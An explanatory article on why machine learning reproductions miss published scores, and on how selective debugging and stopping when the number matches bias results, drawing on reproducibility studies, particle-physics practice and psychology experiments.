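# Selective debugging and stopping rules when a machine learning reproduction misses the published number

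## What it means when a reproduction misses the published number

In machine learning, a reproduction is a new attempt to obtain a result that other researchers have published, either by running their code or by writing a new program from the description in their paper. Suppose researchers report that their image classifier labels 78.0% of test pictures correctly. Another researcher follows their paper, runs the experiment and gets 75.5%. The reproduction has missed the published number, 78.0%, by 2.5 percentage points.

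A training run is one complete execution of the procedure that fits a model to example data. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Hyperparameters are values that people choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. A setting is any choice in the pipeline other than the seed, including hyperparameters, data preparation, software versions and the method of computing the score. The test set is data that the researcher keeps out of training and uses only to measure the score. Scores vary across seeds, and their standard deviation measures how far they typically fall from the average. The tolerance is the largest difference from the published number that still counts as a match, and any larger difference is a miss.

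Whether 75.5% is a miss depends on the tolerance, and researchers have chosen different ones. As a last resort, Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, accepted scores within 10% of the published ones. Under that rule, any score of 70.2% or higher would count as a match for the classifier above. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) fixed a band of 20% in advance. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that reproduce papers, does not allow graders to loosen the tolerance while grading.

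*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the tolerance on how much the reruns vary. Five people rerun each experiment on separate servers. The published number is compatible if it lies within about 3.04 standard deviations of the average of the five scores or within 1% of that average, whichever range is wider. (The 3.04 is 2.776 × √(1 + 1/5), where 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution for five observations at 95% coverage and the square root allows for the uncertainty in an average of only five runs.) Suppose the published score is 78.0% and five reruns of the classifier average 75.5%. The published score is a miss if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, which gives a tolerance of about 1.5 points, but a match if it is 1.0 points, which gives a tolerance of about 3.0.

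### Five explanations for one gap

The most obvious explanation is an error in the reproduction, but the person rerunning the experiment may have inherited that error from the released code. Wang and colleagues describe a paper on shrinking neural networks whose released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label without warning. An AI agent running this code got a loss (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 8.898, compared with 2.303 in the paper. With the labels corrected, the loss was 2.288.

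Authors also leave settings out. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a paper's authors did not state how its score combined several distances. An agent added up four of them and reported 60, but the intended measurement was their average, 15. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) covers seven papers on detecting AI-generated images, four of which had reproductions that disagreed with the reported numbers. Discussion with the original authors resolved three of the four disagreements, one of which came from a difference in data preprocessing. Sometimes a paper and its code conflict. Wang and colleagues found a learning rate of 0.0001 in one paper and 0.001 in its code.

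*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 reproduction problems that users had reported on the code pages of 1,149 recent machine learning papers. Depending on the conference, between 52% and 59% of the reports concerned a "silent wrong setup", in which the released setup differs from the one the paper intends even though individual scripts may run without error. These percentages are shares of reports, from papers that had at least one, so they do not give the fraction of papers with the problem.

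A miss can also come from chance. *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) includes a reproduction of TS2Vec, an existing time series model, on 128 datasets. The average accuracy was 82.10%, close to the published 82.87%, but eight datasets came out more than 5 points low and none came out more than 5 points high. The team reran those eight with four more seeds. On one of them, PLAID, accuracy ranged from 19.4% to 44.1% across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points. Even the best seed was 12 points below the published 56.1%, and the team left the case unresolved.

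Fixing the seed does not remove all the randomness, because the software and hardware matter too. *RecourseBench* (2026) gives three reasons. Random numbers come in a sequence, so running the parts of a program in a different order gives them different numbers. Processors differ in how they carry out arithmetic, and a new release of PyTorch, a deep learning library, can change low-level operations. The arithmetic differences come from rounding, since computers store most numbers only approximately. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) note in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* that different hardware and implementations need not produce identical results. The *Checkpoint Reload* team ran two seeds twice each, and the result for one seed was inside the 20% band on the first run and outside it on the second.

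The remaining explanation is that the published number is wrong or lucky. If the original authors tried several seeds and reported the best score, a faithful rerun will usually fall short of it. Their code may also contain a bug that raises the score. Raff mentions this possibility in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, his article for The Gradient about his study, when he explains why he avoided authors' code.

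### How often the published number is wrong

Readers can sometimes catch a wrong number without running any code. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, checked 2,456 results from 49 papers on software defect prediction, where a model predicts which parts of a program contain bugs. Each result is based on four counts: buggy parts the model flagged, buggy parts it missed, bug-free parts it flagged, and bug-free parts it didn't flag. The usual scores are all calculated from these counts, so a few scores are often enough to work out the rest and check whether the reported scores are consistent.

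Suppose a model flags 80% of the defective parts and 20% of the sound ones, and half of the parts it flags are defective. Then 20% of all parts must be defective. If the paper reports that 35% are, something in it is wrong.

Shepperd and colleagues found demonstrable errors in 22 of the 49 papers. Sixteen had inconsistent counts, and seven ran many significance tests without tightening the threshold; one paper had both problems. The testing fault can spoil a conclusion but doesn't change an accuracy figure, so only the inconsistent counts bear on whether a target is right. Fourteen of the 49 papers gave too little information to check their counts, so the relevant rate is 16 of 35. An inconsistency may be only a typing mistake, and the papers are a convenience sample from one part of the field.

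Later work suggests that this is not just a local problem. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) found 427 issues in 101 papers from 2019 to 2023, and only one paper had none, although many of the issues concern design and reporting rather than wrong figures. It also cites an audit of medical image processing by Fazekas and Kovács, which found inconsistent scores in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers.

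### Why the size of the miss does not settle the matter

Wang and colleagues write a measured score as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the average score that the experiment would give if people ran it exactly as specified, D is the lasting shift from anything done differently, and ε is random variation. Bugs, wrong settings and changed software go into D, while seeds go into ε. More runs average out ε and do nothing to D.

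The published number is also just one observation, so it has a shift and a random part of its own. Subtract one score from the other and μ drops out:

gap = (D − D_published) + (ε − ε_published)

The researcher can see only the gap, here −2.5, not the four terms on the right. A bug that lowers the reproduction's score by 2.5 points would produce this gap. So would bad luck that lowers the rerun's score by 1.25 points combined with good luck that raised the original's by 1.25, or a flawless rerun of an experiment with a bug that raised its score by 2.5 points. Terms can also cancel, so a reproduction with a serious bug and a lucky seed can score exactly 78.0%.

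The size of the gap can rule out chance if the researcher knows how much scores vary between runs. If two scores come from faithful single runs, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. Assuming a normal distribution, a gap of at least 2.5 points then occurs about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points per run, it occurs about 38% of the time, and with 0.3 points, almost never. Many authors publish a single score with no measure of scatter, so the researcher has to estimate it from reruns. Ruling out chance still leaves the other four explanations possible.

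The direction of misses gives a little information about their cause. According to *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), one large analysis found that only 14.03% of pairs of original and reproduced scores matched exactly, and that reproductions came out worse in 59.2% of cases. Chance alone would make better and worse results about equally common, so something else is lowering the reproduced scores. The direction doesn't identify the cause, because mistakes by reproducers, settings that only the original authors knew and lucky published numbers would all make reproductions come out worse.

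### How often reproductions fail

Raff's study is the largest attempt to reproduce papers from their text. Between 2012 and 2017, he tried to implement 255 papers, published from 1984 on, without using the authors' code. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. For claims that ranked methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to agree, and a claimed speed-up only had to be within the same order of magnitude. A 10% tolerance applied to cases that fitted none of these. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers (63.5%).

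Raff did not record why the 93 failed. From memory, he blames unclear notation and papers that left out steps, gradients or hyperparameters, and he rarely suspected that a result was false. He considers his success rate a lower bound, since specialists might succeed where he did not. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think it is probably too high, because his papers covered a narrow range of methods and each implementation gave him practice for the next. In Raff's data, the year in which he first attempted a paper had no significant relation to success, which is some evidence against the practice effect.

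Raff found a correlation between tables and reproducibility: papers with more tables were easier to reproduce, while papers with more graphs were not. He suspects this is because a table "gives a target to meet and measure against". An exact target helps people notice their mistakes, but it also gives them a point at which to stop looking for more.

Gundersen and colleagues used authors' code where they could find it. They took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and set aside eight that needed unobtainable data or hardware. Of the 22 they attempted, they reproduced six fully and five partly, failed to reproduce six, and got no result for five. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with both code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 with data alone (33%). "Partly" is a generous label, since a single experiment that supported the original conclusion was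 enough. The group with both code and data is also small, so one different outcome would change its rate by 14 points.

That fragility matters because others have built on the figures. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to screen 56,800 conference papers and found that the share of empirical papers with both code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Applying the 86% and 33% rates, they estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. The growth in sharing is solid, but the reproducibility estimate also depends on those two rates, which come from 22 papers.

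Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on recent work. Their reproducers used the papers' own code to rerun 1,463 results from 36 papers at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The published number was compatible with the reruns for 70.3% of results. Another 12.5% ran but disagreed with the published number, 12.7% failed because of missing files or broken code, and 4.4% needed computing power or access that the team lacked. About 15% of the results that ran were therefore misses. The conference had selected these papers as spotlights, so the rate may well be higher elsewhere. Some of the matches are also weak evidence, because for nearly a third of them the five reruns spread over more than 10% of the published score, and a tolerance that wide is easy to satisfy.

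These rates are not directly comparable because the studies ended their attempts under different rules. Gundersen and colleagues gave each paper at most 40 hours. Wang and colleagues did not let their reproducers keep repeating valid runs to bring the scores closer to the published value. Raff had no limit, and one paper took him four and a half years of on-and-off work. In a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) found start and end dates for 90 of his successes, which took a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8. He proposes treating a failure as a paper that nobody has reproduced yet. This is fair to the original authors, but it gives a researcher no reason ever to stop after a miss, whereas a match ends the work immediately.

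The researcher who got 75.5% could write to the paper's authors. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered his questions and one of the 24 whose authors did not, though a reply may also have spurred him to try harder. The researcher could also look for bugs, run more seeds, try settings the paper doesn't specify, or report the miss as it stands. Several of these could bring the score to 78.0%, even if the change has nothing to do with what the original authors did. The researcher therefore needs a way to choose the next step and a reason to stop other than reaching 78.0%.

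## Searching for errors only when the number is unwelcome

Selective debugging means searching harder for errors when a result is unwelcome than when it is welcome. Suppose the researcher who got 75.5% instead of 78.0% spends three days reading the code and discovers that it crops some test pictures wrongly. If the first run had scored 77.9%, the same researcher would probably have recorded a successful reproduction and left the cropping mistake in the code.

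The unwelcome result is usually a miss, because it suggests that the researcher has done something wrong, whereas a match lets them get on with whatever they wanted the method for. But a researcher who hopes to beat the published method may be happy to see it do badly, and then nobody looks into the miss.

### The physicist's bug hunt

In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow (2003) told an audience of statisticians that physicists often look for a bug in their analysis if their number disagrees with accepted theory or with other experiments. "You will probably find one," Barlow adds. They then keep searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable, although in principle the experiment ends when they extract a number from their data and compare it with theory.

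The physicist will probably find a bug because most analysis programs of any size contain mistakes. A long enough search will turn one up whether or not it caused the disagreement. Suppose the bug is real and correctly fixing it moves the number. If the number moves toward the accepted value, the bug looks like the explanation, but if it moves away, the search continues. Barlow accepts the searching but objects that the physicist stops on reaching agreement, rather than on honestly believing that no substantial source of bias remains.

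Barlow gives two reasons to think that this affects real results. One comes from the Particle Data Group, which combines the world's measurements of particle properties. Some of its values have changed significantly over the years, yet never by more than one standard deviation. Independent measurements should differ from the truth by more than that about a third of the time. (Successive values of a running average share much of their data, though, so they ought to move less than fresh measurements would.)

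The other reason is that measurements from two particle colliders, LEP and the SLC, agreed "far too well" with each other and with theory. The usual check is to divide each measurement's distance from the prediction by the measurement's stated uncertainty, square the result and average the squares. The average should be close to 1. If every measurement lay half its stated uncertainty from the prediction, the average would be 0.25. Barlow reports a figure well below 1.

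Selective debugging would produce this pattern, but so would overstated uncertainties, which Barlow criticizes in the same article. He says some physicists guess at an uncertainty, inflate it to be safe and call it "conservative", while others add in variations that don't belong. Either practice makes results look closer to the prediction than they should, even if everyone debugs impartially. So the suspicious agreement is evidence that something is wrong with the numbers or their error bars, but not of how much selective debugging contributes.

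*Blind analysis* (2015), a Nature essay by the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, opens with the same pattern. Decades ago, they write, Richard Feynman and other physicists noticed that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to the published values than expected given the measurement errors. In PsyPost's *‘Blind analysis’ could reduce bias in social science, biology research* (2015), Perlmutter explains that this can happen because people tend to look for errors only after a surprising result. Since an analysis often contains hidden bugs or allows more than one reasonable approach, they find something to change when they look again, and the final result tends to be closer to earlier ones.

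Perlmutter's version is broader than Barlow's because it includes changes that don't fix anything. A researcher who switches from one reasonable way of resizing images to another may well remember the switch as a bug fix if the score improves, though nothing was broken. MacCoun and Perlmutter recommend hiding the result until debugging is over. Stanford News reports that some particle physicists and cosmologists already consider this essential.

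The problem is probably worse in machine learning reproductions than in these physics measurements, because a reproducer often has only a published score to aim at, with no stated uncertainty. A physicist usually compares a result with a value that has an uncertainty attached and often draws on several experiments.

### Why this is not fraud or p-hacking

Selective debugging differs from fraud, in which a researcher invents a score or reports one from a run they know to be broken. Someone who debugs selectively may describe every step truthfully and make only correct repairs, and an auditor who reviewed the changes might approve all of them. The problem is the checks that the researcher did not make but would have made after a different result, which leave no trace in the code.

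Researchers may not notice that they are searching for errors selectively. In a passage that Inside Higher Ed quotes, MacCoun and Perlmutter list several motives that distort conclusions, including supporting one's own theory, refuting competitors and avoiding "odd" results. They say these biases can be conscious or unconscious, and can arise even in a sincere search for truth.

P-hacking is more similar to selective debugging. A researcher who p-hacks analyses the data in several ways and reports an analysis that passes the threshold for statistical significance. This requires running at least two analyses and discarding at least one. Selective debugging can happen on the first run, if the researcher doesn't check the code because it produced a welcome number. And a researcher who does fix a bug has a good reason to discard the earlier version, since it was wrong. Selective debugging is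 therefore harder to spot and criticise than p-hacking.

*Biased Debugging* (2013), a post on a neuroscience blog, compares biased debugging with more familiar ways of fishing for results and calls it "more insidious". It starts from an error in an analysis by the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack. The faulty result fitted the hypothesis, and the error came to light, before publication, only when someone else analysed the same data independently and couldn't get the same answer. The post argues that it was almost certainly no coincidence that the surviving error supported the hypothesis. That may be right, but one case can't establish it, because some errors will by chance push a result the way the researcher hoped.

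Confirmation bias is a much wider idea than searching for errors only when a number is unwelcome. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, describe it as a tendency to seek out, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that fit existing beliefs. Edwards and Smith (1996) address the part most relevant here, that people tend to accept arguments at face value when they fit their beliefs and scrutinise them when they don't.

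Selective debugging is a similar unevenness in how people check their own work, but it doesn't require believing the result. A researcher can doubt that the classifier ever reached 78.0% and still hope for a match because the project is due on Friday. Checking a surprising result harder than an expected one is often sensible, so the unevenness isn't necessarily a bias, and this makes the experiments on checking difficult to interpret.

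### How people check results they dislike

In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and watched to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same thing.

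Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of an experiment in which people who hoped to see green on a test waited a lot longer before accepting the result than people who hoped not to. The participants decided for themselves when the test was over, much as a reproducer decides when the debugging is over. Those hoping for green kept waiting because the result might still change in their favor, while the others already had the answer they wanted.

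Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from information on cards that they turned over one at a time. The information was very unfavorable, and participants could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something better, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

Both experiments show unequal searching, but not that it was irrational. Most people who feel well expect to be healthy, so a strip that indicates illness is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it's reasonable to doubt a surprising result from an unfamiliar test. The student experiment partly shares this problem, since people may expect more of someone they like. Separating the effect of surprise from the effect of unwelcomeness requires a result that is surprising but welcome.

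Fugelsang and colleagues studied scientists at three leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States, where one of the team, Kevin Dunbar, attended and recorded weekly meetings. They analysed 12 meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results, 223, went against the scientists' predictions. The scientists blamed the method for 196 of these (88%), for instance by suspecting a wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. When results agreed with their predictions, they typically went straight to the next planned experiment.

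The scientists followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and in 84 cases the finding came back. They then changed their minds fairly readily, giving 51 theoretical explanations and only 33 that blamed the method. In interviews after the meetings, they defended their initial suspicion by saying that experimental methods go wrong very often.

The follow-ups lend this defence some support. If 84 of 154 findings recurred, as many as 70 did not, and it would have been a mistake to build a theory on those. A finding that recurs can still be wrong, for example if the incubator is set to the same wrong temperature both times. But the defence covers only the unexpected results. If methods go wrong very often, some of the 194 expected results must also have come from faulty methods. After an expected result, the laboratories usually went on to the next experiment, so a mistake behind it might be noticed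 only if it caused problems later.

In a second study, Fugelsang and colleagues tested 32 people under controlled conditions. The participants read about a red pill that was supposed to affect mood, with an explanation that made this sound plausible, implausible or neither. They then saw the outcomes of 40 patients, one at a time. Happiness was more common with the red pill than with a blue one, by 70 percentage points in the strong version of the data and 30 in the weak version. After every ten patients, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused the happiness.

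Strong data raised the average rating by 2.03 points over weak data when the theory was plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it was implausible. People were discounting evidence that didn't fit, but this effect faded. The interaction between theory and data was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40, although with 32 participants a small effect could easily have remained.

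This is fairly encouraging for science in general, since it suggests that people accept an unwelcome result if they see it often enough. That tendency may not help much with reproductions, because a researcher who is debugging changes the code between runs, whereas the biologists repeated an experiment and got the same odd finding again. After five misses in a row, the researcher may believe they have fixed four bugs and have at least one to go, rather than that they have seen the same result five times.

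None of these participants was rerunning machine learning code. Experienced computing researchers have described the same habit, but their accounts don't measure it. In *Effective Communication of Scientific Results*, Amaral (2024) says that a researcher who expects a change to speed up a computer system will readily accept measurements that show a speed-up, but will question the experiment and carefully inspect each step if they show a slowdown. Amaral advises inspecting the steps carefully in both cases.

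He also gives an example of a check that didn't depend on whether anybody liked the answer. His group was timing programs on graphics processors and noticed that repeated measurements varied more than they should. In the raw data, the group found that the same programs ran more slowly later in a batch. The processors were heating up, and an automatic feature that the group had forgotten to switch off was slowing them down. The variation would have looked just as odd if the averages had been what the group wanted.

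### The case for searching harder after a miss

Psychologists disagree about how much of this behaviour is a mistake. *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis (Jettinghoff, 2025), describes the view that a lot of apparently biased reasoning is sound Bayesian inference, in which people combine new evidence with what they already had reason to believe. If new information contradicts a large body of earlier evidence, it is reasonable to examine it more closely than information that agrees.

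For a reproduction, the argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that 30% of reproductions contain a bug that matters. Suppose also that a reproduction with such a bug misses the published number 90% of the time, and one without a bug misses it 20% of the time, through bad luck or small differences in setup. Out of 100 reproductions:

- 30 have a bug, of which 27 miss and 3 match;
- 70 have no bug, of which 14 miss and 56 match.

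Of the 41 misses, 27 have a bug, so a miss raises the probability of a bug from 30% to 66%. Of the 59 matches, only 3 have a bug, so a match lowers it to 5%. Code that misses is therefore about 13 times as likely to contain a bug as code that matches. A researcher with one free afternoon should spend it checking the miss. On these numbers, Amaral's advice to check both equally would waste a lot of time.

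This is a good argument, and because of it selective debugging can't be dismissed as wishful thinking. But it depends heavily on the 20%. A bug-free reproduction will land near the published number only if that number is close to what the experiment really gives. If the published number came from a lucky seed or a bug in the original experiment, a bug-free reproduction should usually miss it.

Suppose that when the published number is wrong, reproductions miss it 90% of the time whether or not they contain a bug. The results then depend on how often published numbers are wrong:

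| Chance that the published number is wrong | Chance that a bug-free reproduction misses | Chance of a bug after a miss | Chance of a bug after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 25% | 38% | 51% | 6% |
| 50% | 55% | 41% | 9% |
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, a miss gives the researcher no information about their own code. The row for 50% is close to the rate of inconsistent counts that Shepperd and colleagues found, 16 papers in 35. Even if that rate overstates how often targets are wrong, a miss is weaker evidence of a bug than it seems to someone who assumes the published number is correct.

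The view Jettinghoff describes also refers to a *large body* of earlier evidence. A result that conflicts with fifty independent measurements deserves more suspicion than one that conflicts with a single published score. Unless the published score came from more seeds or more thoroughly checked code, there is no clear reason to trust it over the reproduction's.

The assumption that 90% of reproductions with a bug miss the published number can also be wrong. A researcher who runs the original code also runs its bugs, and these tend to produce the published number. Suppose half of the reproductions with a bug match because they share the bug with the original. Then 15 of the 30 match, along with the same 56 bug-free ones, and the chance of a bug after a match is 21% instead of 5%. A very wide tolerance would cause a similar problem.

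In four of his studies, Jettinghoff found that people doubted good information that challenged their preferred beliefs. A Bayesian could defend that doubt, but the participants also treated weak information, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it favoured what they wanted to believe. Reasonable caution about surprises doesn't explain that. The studies concern everyday beliefs rather than laboratory work, but the parallel would be a researcher who runs one seed, gets a result within a generous tolerance and calls the paper reproduced.

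By the same Bayesian argument, if a miss is a reason to search, a search that finds nothing is a reason to stop. Suppose a careful search would find an existing bug 80% of the time. Of the 41 reproductions that missed, 27 have a bug, and the search would find 21.6 of them on average, leaving 5.4 with an undiscovered bug and 14 with none. The probability of a bug after a search that finds nothing is therefore 28%. If a second search is equally likely to find a bug that the first overlooked, and it also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 7%.

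After two fruitless searches, the chance of a bug is nearly as low as the 5% for a reproduction that matched at once. The researcher should therefore be about as confident in the code as after a match, even though the score is still 75.5%. This assumes the searches were good, which is a strong assumption. Continuing until the score reaches 78.0% needs some other justification. In the 14 bug-free reproductions, it means looking for a bug that doesn't exist, and a match after a dozen changes is weaker evidence than a match on the first run.

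### When a miss is good news

Now suppose the researcher has invented a new classifier, which scores 77.0%, and is rerunning the published one only as a baseline, meaning an existing method that a new method has to beat. The new classifier loses by a point if the baseline scores 78.0%, but if the baseline scores 75.5%, the new one wins by 1.5 points and the researcher has a publishable result.

Under the original assumptions, a baseline that comes out at 75.5% still has a 66% chance of containing a bug. Researchers who search because a miss is evidence of a bug would therefore search here too, while those who search because a miss is annoying would not. This result is surprising but welcome, a combination the enzyme test lacked, so baselines are better than ordinary reproductions for finding out which reason leads researchers to search.

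López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021), in *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, expect researchers to look harder for errors when a result disappoints them. Their field works on algorithms that solve problems by repeatedly altering candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. They write that if a new algorithm performs badly, its inventor will probably check the code and setup carefully, but is less likely to suspect a problem if it performs very well. The bias is reversed for a competitor's algorithm, because an error that makes it look bad supports the inventor's view that the new one is better.

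Researchers remove the errors that hurt their own methods, but leave in the errors that help them and the errors that hurt the baseline. Over many papers, comparisons therefore tend to favour the new method, even if everyone writes their code honestly.

Published errors aren't reliably corrected. López-Ibáñez and colleagues searched three journals in their field in November 2020 and found 8 published corrections among 2,484 papers. The search didn't count uncorrected errors, but it's hard to believe that only 0.3% of the papers contained mistakes. The researchers also describe a bug in one implementation of an algorithm. The bug spread to many other software packages because few people had written independent versions, and it may have affected the results of hundreds of papers.

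Recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, provide a well-known example of weak baselines. Over five years, numerous papers had compared new methods with older ones on MovieLens 10M, a standard set of ten million film ratings. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) set up one of the older methods, matrix factorization, more carefully. It beat its own previously reported results and those of every newer method, which showed that the apparent progress on this benchmark had depended on poorly set up baselines.

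A more recent case comes from language-model training. AdamW has been the standard optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it learns) for years, although many papers have claimed that their own optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, each thoroughly tuned, on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the new optimizers had a smaller advantage over a well-tuned baseline than their inventors had claimed. The speedup also shrank as the models grew, to about 1.1 times at the largest size, so unequal tuning accounts for only part of the difference.

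Neither case proves that the researchers wanted weak baselines. Tuning someone else's method well takes time and know-how, and researchers naturally understand a method they invented better than the alternatives. Rendle and colleagues stress how difficult it is to run baselines properly, and point to the enormous effort that went into getting good results from simple methods during the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings. But ignorance isn't a complete excuse, because a researcher who doesn't know how to get the best out of a baseline can still notice that its result is suspiciously low, though doing anything about it takes some motivation.

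An untuned baseline can also perform poorly without having a bug. The code may do exactly what the researcher intended, but with a learning rate that suits the method badly. The two methods received unequal effort, and a reader who sees only the final table can't tell that one row took a month of work and the other an afternoon.

Critics of a paper can have the same incentive. A researcher who sets out to show that a published result is wrong wants the reproduction to miss, and may be slow to check their own code for errors when it does. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) make this argument about psychology in *Replicator Degrees of Freedom Allow Publication of Misleading Failures to Replicate*. Researchers who repeat a study have to make many choices about its design and analysis, just as the original researchers did. Bryan and colleagues use data from a dispute over whether the wording of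 survey questions could raise voter turnout to show that commonly accepted choices can make a finding appear to have failed when the data support it.

Bryan was the lead author of the original turnout study, so he had a strong motive to search a failed replication for errors. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and someone with no stake might never have looked so closely. But each side in the dispute had a motive to check the other's work harder than its own. Bryan and colleagues also argue that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, does not adequately solve the problem. Critics can commit in advance to a design that is unlikely to detect the effect, follow it exactly, and truthfully report that they did not find the effect.

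## Stopping when the number agrees

The researcher who got 75.5% needs some way to decide when debugging is over, and the usual one is to stop when the score agrees with the paper. Few people would defend this as a rule, but it is easy to write down as an algorithm:

1. Run the experiment.
2. Compare the score with the published number.
3. If the difference is within the tolerance, stop and report a match.
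4. Otherwise change something (fix a bug, adjust a setting, try another seed) and go back to step 1.

Barlow described more or less this routine among particle physicists. It ends only at step 3, which depends on the score alone. A researcher can therefore stop without fixing any bugs if the score is within the tolerance, but has to keep looking if it is outside, even after fixing every bug.

To see what comes out of the loop, take Wang and colleagues' formula for a score and split the lasting shift, D, into separate errors:

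score = true value + errors still in the code + noise

The true value is μ, and each error adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. In practice, fixing one bug can change the effect of another, but simply adding the effects is enough to show the problem.

### Three bugs and a false match

Suppose the true value is 76.0, so the published 78.0 is two points too high. The reproduction has three bugs. Two lower the score, by 1.5 and 1.0 points, and the third raises it by 2.0, perhaps because copies of some test images leaked into the training data. Ignoring noise, the first run gives 76.0 − 1.5 − 1.0 + 2.0 = 75.5. With a tolerance of half a point, anything from 77.5 to 78.5 counts as a match.

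The researcher finds the bugs one at a time and fixes each one correctly. There are six possible orders:

| Order of discovery | Score after each fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −1.0, +2.0 | 77.0, 78.0 | Match, with the +2.0 bug still there |
| −1.0, −1.5, +2.0 | 76.5, 78.0 | Match, with the +2.0 bug still there |
| −1.5, +2.0, −1.0 | 77.0, 75.0, 76.0 | No bugs left, still a miss |
| −1.0, +2.0, −1.5 | 76.5, 74.5, 76.0 | No bugs left, still a miss |
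| +2.0, −1.5, −1.0 | 73.5, 75.0, 76.0 | No bugs left, still a miss |
| +2.0, −1.0, −1.5 | 73.5, 74.5, 76.0 | No bugs left, still a miss |

Two of the six orders end in a false match. If all six orders are equally likely, the average final score is 76.7, so stopping at a match has moved the average 0.7 points towards the published number, even though every repair was correct.

One in three is probably an underestimate. A researcher whose score is too low will tend to look for problems that lower scores, such as too few training steps, before looking for leaked test pictures. That makes the first two orders more likely than the rest.

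In the other four orders, the researcher fixes every bug and gets the correct score, 76.0, but the loop continues because that score doesn't match the published number. Since no bugs remain, any further change alters something that was already right. In this example, the algorithm can only stop at a wrong score or keep going.

Widening the tolerance at first increases the number of false stops. At 1.0 points, 77.0 counts as a match, and three of the six orders stop too early. At 1.5 points, four do. The correct score counts as a match only at 2.0 points, and the same four orders still stop too early at that tolerance.

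The outcome is also worse if the researcher keeps only the changes that narrow the gap to 78.0. Fixing the +2.0 bug always widens that gap, so the researcher would undo the repair as a mistake, and all six orders would end at 78.0 with the leaked pictures still in the training data.

Errors can also cancel before anyone starts looking. Suppose the same code has the same three bugs, but the paper reports 76.0, which is right. The first run gives 75.5, within half a point, and the researcher stops there. The conclusion about the paper is true, but the bugs can still do harm because people reuse code that has reproduced a paper. If someone runs this program on a dataset with no leaked pictures, the 2.0-point bonus disappears, the other two bugs remain, and the method looks 2.5 points worse than it is.

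### Bugs that barely touch the score

A bug can also go unnoticed when scores are compared because it has almost no effect on them. In *The Challenge of Reproducible ML*, Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam (2021) tried to measure how much real bugs in PyTorch change the models trained with it. They began with 737 bugs from the library's release notes and kept the 439 that were silent, meaning that they didn't crash the program, stop it from compiling, or result from the user's own mistake. They then picked 115 of these that seemed likely to matter, favouring faults in gradients and mathematical functions.

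For each bug, they tried to build two versions of PyTorch, one from just before the fix and one from just after. They succeeded for 49 bugs, 18 of which reached the final analysis. They trained an image classifier about 50 times with each version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, keeping the data and the seed the same.

Only one of the 18 repairs made a statistically significant difference. It fixed a bug in code for a type of network the classifier didn't use, so the researchers treated the result as an outlier. This seems right, since 18 tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm even if none of the repairs had an effect.

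Scores in the experiment varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points, so comparing two averages of 50 runs should usually reveal a shift of 0.1 to 0.3 points. If the bugs affected this classifier at all, the effect was probably too small for a reproducer with a tolerance of half a point to notice.

Rivera-Landos and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in their study, which is that they couldn't confirm that the faulty code ever ran during training. The results therefore don't show that silent bugs are harmless, since some of these bugs may have had no effect only because they were never triggered. A reproducer can't tell from the score whether a bug was harmless or never triggered, because the score is fine in both cases and the bug is still in the code.

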